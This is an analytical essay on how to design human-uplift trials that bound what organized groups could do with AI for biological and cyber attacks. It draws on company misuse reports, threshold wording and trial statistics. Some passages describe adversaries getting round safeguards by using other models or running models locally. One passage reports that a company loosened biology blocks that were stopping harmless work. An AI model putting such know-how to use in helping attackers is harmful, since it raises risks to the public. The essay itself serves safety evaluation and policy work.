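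In computer security, there are enough cases of malicious use to count. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail.

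Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Claude itself graded the users' skill from their prompts and tools, so the measure is rough. The highest-scoring operation used no more attack techniques than dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its operators had built a scaffold that let the model carry out many stages by itself.

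OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes much larger organizations. Status reports from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement pointed to an influence effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The effort also ran AI models on its own computers. ChatGPT refused to help plan one campaign, and the user's later reports suggest the campaign went ahead without it. The publication also describes a scam operation, very likely based in Cambodia, with separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this.

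Organized adversaries mostly added AI to an organization that already worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that they repeatedly built it into existing routines, and that more of them were using several models. Some AI-written posts reached tens of thousands of people while others from the same batch reached almost nobody, so the content alone didn't decide whether a campaign succeeded. The popularity of the accounts that posted it seems to have mattered more. Trial participants have no established routines or popular accounts to combine with AI.

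The companies' reports can't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same groups would have done without AI. The reports also cover only the groups the companies caught. A group that runs a model entirely on its own computers may never appear in them.

### The effect of each difference

The table compares a typical trial with an organized group. The last column gives the likely error from using the trial's success rate with AI to predict the group's.

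| Difference | Typical trial | Organized group | Trial's likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Volunteers who can leave | Members who may persist through years of failure | Understates |
| Time | Hours to eight weeks | Years, often with interruptions | Understates |
| Money | A fixed set of tools | Can buy staff, equipment and computing | Understates |
| Division of labour | Usually none | Specialized roles, with some process loss | Usually understates |
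| Hiring of experts | Novices, or specialists whom the organizers choose | Can recruit for missing skills | Understates if the trial used novices |
| Secrecy | Nothing to hide | Has to hide purchases and limit who knows | Overstates |
| Equipment | Organizers supply it | Has to acquire it, unless members already run a laboratory | Overstates |
| Safeguards | Often switched off | Block some requests on some models | Overstates, unless the group has a capable model without them |

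Five of the eight differences make a trial understate what the group could do, but a single missing requirement can cancel all the other advantages, so the count is misleading. A laboratory trial estimates the chance of success for people who already have a laboratory. Applying that estimate to a group without a laboratory requires multiplying it by the chance that the group gets one.

Suppose a trial finds success rates of 5% without AI and 15% with it, and a real group has a one in ten chance of obtaining a suitable laboratory. The group's overall chances of success are then 0.5% and 1.5%. The risk ratio is still 3, but the absolute gain has fallen from 10 percentage points to 1. If the group's extra time and people triple both of the trial's success rates, to 15% and 45%, its overall chances rise to 1.5% and 4.5%, a gain of 3 points. The trial would then greatly understate the group's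 success rates once it had a laboratory, but still overstate how much AI adds to its overall chance of success.

That calculation assumes that AI doesn't help the group obtain the laboratory. If it does, the true gain is larger. State-linked scientists like those in Anthropic's report often have a laboratory already, so this correction doesn't apply to them, but they still have the advantages of time and staff.

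Unlike the other obstacles, safeguards affect only the people using AI. When they work, they reduce the gain without changing the control arm's result. When a group can use another model, the safeguards' effect depends on how much worse that model is. Switching safeguards off in a trial gives a reasonable estimate of the model's full contribution, but it doesn't show what a commercial product would contribute.

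Secrecy could raise or lower the gain from using a model. It could make a model more useful by cutting people off from outside experts, as Active Site's ban on human help may have done. But every question to a commercial model leaves a record with the company, and such records led Anthropic to the cell in Yemen. A cautious group might therefore ask much less than a trial participant, who has nothing to fear.

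Motivation is the hardest difference to quantify. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, so they earned the same whether or not they solved the problem. Committed people would probably try harder, but Aum's members were committed enough to kill and still weren't careful scientists.

### Whether to study novices or experts

Some critics of Active Site's trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Aum's biological programme had a trained scientist in charge, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. People with some training know what to ask, can recognize a bad answer, and may lack only one or two skills that a model can supply, so they would benefit before novices do. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could release several models that already give experts dangerous help.

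The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 Americans with biology PhDs. For AI to add as many successes among experts as among novices, it would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's.

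A gap that large is possible. If AI raised a novice's chance of success by a thousandth of a percentage point and an expert's by 10 points, the expected number of extra successes would be 0.003 among the 300 novices and 0.02 among the experts. The argument from numbers is strong only if AI gives novices a real chance of finishing, and Active Site's result doesn't settle whether it does.

The reply also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want mass killing, and that everyone acts alone. A group can include both experts and novices. In the example, one American in 1,500 has a biology PhD. At that rate, a random group of 10,000 people, the size of Aum's Japanese membership, would include six or seven. Most of them might refuse to take part, but the group would need only one or two who agreed. Other members could work under their direction without knowing the purpose, as many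 of Aum's ordinary members apparently did.

I think the critics are right about organized groups, and that the trial results matter more for people acting alone. But "expert" is too broad a category for choosing trial participants. The head of Aum's programme had far too much training to count as a novice in Active Site's trial, yet he lacked the practical skill the work required. The generalist biologists in Anthropic's June exercise are the closest match to him in the recent studies.

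## Which trial conditions would bound what determined teams could do

The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had years to work, plenty of money and other people to help. No public trial has tested anyone in that position with an AI model. A company that wants to claim its model would not have enabled such a group has to extrapolate from trials of people with less time, money and help.

### What success and failure can show

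A participant's success with AI proves that at least one person of that kind can do the task with that model under those conditions. Failure proves much less, because someone with more time, more skill or better tools might have succeeded. It bounds only what people without such advantages could do.

An *upper bound* is a level that researchers argue the actors' true capability does not exceed. Researchers can get one by making a trial's conditions at least as favourable as the real ones. They can also run a less favourable trial and add a margin to the result, if they can explain why the margin is large enough.

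To bound what determined teams could do, a single trial has to be favourable in every respect that matters. Suppose a project has one step that requires expert knowledge and another that takes six months. Novices given a year would fail at the first step, and experts given two weeks would run out of time on the second. Neither trial would produce a success, but a group of experts with a year might complete the project.

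Margins are a problem because they multiply. Suppose 5% of participants succeed with AI, and extra time, teamwork and preparation could each double that rate. The combined margin is then a factor of eight, and the bound is 40%. If each could triple the rate, the factor is 27 and the bound is above 100%, so the trial can't rule out any success rate.

Anthropic has already had trouble estimating a simpler margin. An early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required tests to include a safety buffer for a sixfold scale-up of its models. In a 2024 review, still posted on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied partly on rough predictions.

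#### How many teams have to fail

Even under ideal conditions, a few failures don't prove much. If each team has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* teams fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that would still produce *n* failures at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Teams that all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
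| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

So when five out of five teams fail, the true success rate could still be almost one in two. The upper limit of 2.62 on the risk ratio in Active Site's trial is also a statistical limit. It accounts for chance variation among novices working alone for eight weeks, and doesn't cover a group with more time or more people.

An upper limit on the success rate with AI also limits the absolute gain, because the control arm's rate can't be below zero. If at most 3% of teams with AI would succeed under generous conditions, AI adds at most 3 percentage points, and researchers don't need a control arm to know that. This doesn't limit the risk ratio, which would be 300 if the success rate rose from 0.01% to 3%.

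### Conditions that would make a trial more generous

Researchers and companies have already used or proposed most of the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Gap it closes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer trial with published time curves | Short deadline | Staff and laboratory time, while the models go out of date | What happens after the last day |
| Stopping only when progress levels off | Arbitrary deadline | An unpredictable end date | Whether progress would have resumed |
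| Groups with mixed skills | Working alone | Several people for each result | How an established group would do |
| Trained users | Poor use of the model | Preparation time for both arms | Tools that nobody has built yet |
| Model without safeguards | Refusals | Developer's cooperation and tight security | What the product would provide with its safeguards on |
| Agent-only arm | Users who hold the model back | Computing | Work by hand, and what a person could add |
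| Expert participants | Lack of background knowledge | Scarce, expensive people | What AI added, if experts can succeed without it |
| Judging by the best result | Averages that hide rare successes | More participants and careful grading | How much was luck |

#### Time

A longer trial is the most direct remedy for a short deadline. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it is supporting longer-term studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skill affect the risk.

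Ending a trial when progress levels off, rather than on a date chosen in advance, works only with many participants. Suppose researchers stop after four weeks without a new success. If 75 people are still trying and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any week, a run that long without a success would happen only about 5% of the time. With ten teams with the same odds, it would happen about 67% of the time, so the researchers would probably stop even though each team would have had a 40% chance of succeeding over the following year.

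Measuring partial progress would make this rule more reliable, since teams complete single steps more often than whole projects. The rule would still fail if teams spent a long time learning or building tools before producing anything. Researchers could reduce that risk by setting a minimum trial length that covers the preparation a determined team would do.

#### People and preparation

Mixed groups come closest to the organizations that concern policymakers, but they are hard to study. In the essay for METR, Righetti expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder than Active Site's. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and the work may need stricter oversight because its results could be dangerous. Success is also harder to define. Graders can compare a novice's work with an established procedure, but a team designing something new may produce a plan that nobody has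 tried.

Expert participants also make it difficult to see what the model contributed, because they can already find credible routes to a catastrophe. When more than a dozen experts worked through scenarios with Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on their ratings of how much the model helped, from 0 to 4. It would have counted ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign that the model might help with novel weapons. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

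Such ratings can't replace a control arm of equally qualified experts, but adding one would double the number of scarce people needed.

Training novices is cheaper than hiring experts, but nobody has shown how much training is enough. Righetti lists how to teach novices to get the most out of new models as an open question for future trials. Researchers could instead put a skilled user in every team, as Anthropic did in its later exercises. This would save months of training, but the skilled user would need to be at least as good as the one a real group could find.

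Specialists can also miss simple ways to improve a model's performance. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing this work.

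#### Models and agents

Testing a model without safeguards covers the possibility that someone gets around them. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. It also commits to saying publicly when its access was too limited for a sound assessment. This disclosure matters for setting an upper bound, because refusals can make a capable model look weak.

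Safeguards can also fail through an ordinary mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters did not run for about 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. A trial with the filters on would have understated what those contractors could have obtained.

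Trials with people take so long that Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier version of the model. It used automated tests to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one, and any bound for the final model depends on that argument. Some developers also run worst-case tests on models modified to be as dangerous as possible. These tests cover actors who could modify a model themselves.

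An agent-only arm is the cheapest addition to a desk trial. Anthropic included one for Mythos Preview to test whether an agent with more tools would close gaps left by the human participants. The arm gave a quick check on whether participants were using the model badly, but it could not provide an upper bound, because the best participants with the model wrote better protocols than any agent did. An agent with a larger token budget, or one working with a skilled person, might have done better still.

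#### The best result or the average

Safety policies are meant to address the rare group that succeeds, so an average can be the wrong measure. Anthropic judged the protocol trial by the average number of critical failures, but in its trial of catastrophic scenarios, a single plan would have been enough to show a notable capability if graders had judged it both credible and greatly improved by the model.

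Whether a trial compares average or best results can change its conclusion. Mythos Preview was clearly better than Opus 4.6 on average, but the best protocol in each group had two critical failures, so there was no difference between the best results.

The best result also depends on how many people take part. If each participant has a 2% chance of producing a workable plan, the chance that at least one does is 18% in a trial with 10 people and 87% in a trial with 100. The best result from ten biologists is therefore a poor guide to what the best of a hundred groups would achieve. Researchers who judge by the best result should say how many real attempts they are trying to represent.

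### What company and government thresholds ask for

The right trial conditions depend on whom a policy is meant to cover, which has changed several times. The table shows how Anthropic has worded its threshold for advanced or novel weapons.

| Version | Who receives the help | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | A team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | Bring the team close to a world-class, state-backed programme |
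| Early 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Help significantly with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| July 2026 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise on weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the July wording. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to complete work that, in a world with only the AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide.

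This team is much closer to an organized adversary than Active Site's participants were. The policy describes the team's money and training but doesn't say how long it has to work, so failure in a 16-hour exercise can't settle the question. Anthropic's separate threshold for known weapons covers individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees. Active Site recruited roughly the right people for that threshold but had them work alone.

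#### The trial each wording would need

The oldest wording would be almost impossible to test directly, because nobody can recruit a state weapons programme as a comparison group. Testing the early 2026 wording requires a control arm and a decision about how large a gain is "significant". A trial of the July wording could compare teams that have the new model with teams that have a world-leading specialist and only 2023 models. A third arm, with neither the new model nor the specialist, would check whether the task requires a specialist.

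Anthropic's June and September exercises, in which every pair had the model, can't show whether it replaces a specialist whom a team doesn't have.

Showing that teams with the model do as well as teams with a specialist also takes a large sample. If the two are truly equal, researchers would need about 50 teams in each arm for an 80% chance of showing that the model's teams are no more than half a standard deviation worse. With half a dozen pairs, finding no clear difference is almost no evidence that the two are equal.

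#### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for several kinds of dangerous capability. For biological and chemical threats, the High level concerns helping novices. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that it is unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to reach that level.

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the success rate it must rule out. Showing that fewer than 0.01% of novices could succeed would take about 30,000 participants with no successes, while showing that most novices would fail takes only a handful. Unless the threshold specifies a success rate, nobody can tell whether a trial shows that a model is below it.

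OpenAI's High level for computer security includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. According to the same critique, AI might help people enormously before it automates their work. A model could therefore fall below the threshold in an agent-only test even though it already makes a skilled team far more dangerous.

The Critical level suits agent tests better. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached this level. The company believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A successful test of the agent alone can show that this capability exists, but a failure would have been harder to interpret.

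Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so these definitions may change.

#### Acting without a bound

Companies have sometimes acted because they could no longer establish an upper bound. Anthropic says it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons. Before reaching a firm conclusion about Astra, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in computer security.

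This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe. It also removes the temptation to treat a small, inconclusive trial as reassuring. But a company still has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on, and an evaluator with enough doubt could never rule anything out.

#### Google DeepMind, the European Union and NIST

The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to actors with low to medium resources. A trial for that threshold would need to give participants more resources than most novices have, but fewer than a state programme has.

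Governments have also started to address test conditions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to match the elicitation that people misusing a model could realistically manage. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, issued in January 2025, also tells developers to consider those people's resources. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the European code and California's law on frontier AI.

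A trial that matches an adversary's resources estimates what that adversary could do. To get an upper bound, evaluators have to give participants more resources than the adversary is likely to have, since they don't know exactly what it has. If they match a typical adversary, about half of real adversaries may be better equipped than the trial assumed.

### Whether generous trials would make every model look dangerous

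The main objection to generous conditions is that almost any model would fail such a test. Experts given a year, a laboratory and a large budget might succeed whichever model they used, so the bound would be correct but useless.

Anthropic's wording from early 2026 had a version of this problem. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company acknowledged that "significant help", read literally, would cover that model and many others, because they make the relevant people more productive in general. It said this reading did not match the risk it was worried about and that it would probably revise the policy. It released the revised threshold in May.

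By August, Anthropic was reporting that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it is reasonable to focus mainly on models substituting for scarce expertise, but worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help, such as making ten ordinary scientists much faster without replacing any world-leading one. Mowshowitz also argues that a company should need very good reasons to relax a threshold that one of its models is about to cross, and should sometimes accept the drawbacks of keeping a rule that now seems mistaken.

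That criticism is persuasive, even if the old wording was too broad. A threshold provides little protection if a company can redefine it after seeing the results, however much time and help the trial gives participants.

Unnecessary safeguards also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them did this. It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology.

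Still, the evidence so far doesn't show that every generous trial would flag every model. No biologist in the protocol trial produced a complete protocol with Mythos Preview, even with its safeguards removed. On the automated Virology Capabilities Test, by contrast, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%, while experts averaged about 22%. Both models passed the level that Anthropic considers notable, so the test could no longer distinguish a worrying model from a less worrying one.

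If very few teams succeed in a generous trial, that is strong evidence that groups with fewer advantages would fail too. If many succeed, researchers should compare them with a control arm that had the same time, people and equipment but no AI, to measure how much of the success came from AI. They could then remove one advantage at a time, such as the expert or the ready-made laboratory, to find out which ones the result depends on.

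This would take several large trials instead of one, so it would be practical only for a few models or for parts of a task.

### The cost of trials and the pace of new models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti doesn't think money is the main obstacle, since one widely used biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test an estimated $0.4 million. Righetti considers skilled operations staff the scarcest resource. Four staff worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting volunteers.

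A trial that could bound what teams can do would have to be larger than Active Site's. To reach the 3% limit in the earlier table, researchers would need to test 100 three-person teams with AI (300 people) and see no successes. A control arm of the same size would bring the total to 600 people, about four times as many as Active Site recruited. At Active Site's cost per person, an eight-week trial of that size would cost about $7.5 million. The true figure could be lower, because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, or much higher if the teams included experts.

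More funding would not make a long trial fast enough to keep up with model releases. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial. A year-long trial would fall further behind. If the length of software task that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in that year. The trial's result would bound what teams could do with a model that most people had stopped using.

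#### Regular trials alongside release tests

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from the tests companies run before each release. Companies would keep using benchmarks for individual models, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them.

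Testing several models together would also save money. With 100 people in each arm, three separate trials of three models would need 600 people, while one trial with a shared control arm would need 400. Righetti suggests a continuous trial for times when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants recruited as new models appear. Each wave would show how results change from model to model, although a single wave might be too small to bound what determined teams could do.

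The proposal lets a company release a model before anyone knows the trial's result. Righetti thinks this can be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. This approach doesn't work for models whose weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. It also fails if the possible harm between trials is too great or the next trial is too far away.

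Long trials have to begin much earlier in those cases. Researchers could test teams with the best model already available, then argue for a margin to cover the next model's improvement. But justifying that margin requires the kind of prediction Anthropic could not make with confidence in 2024.

Righetti estimates that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and advises companies to build them before a trial finds that they are needed. Companies could then correct the filters' mistakes in advance and decide which trial result would make them switch the filters on.
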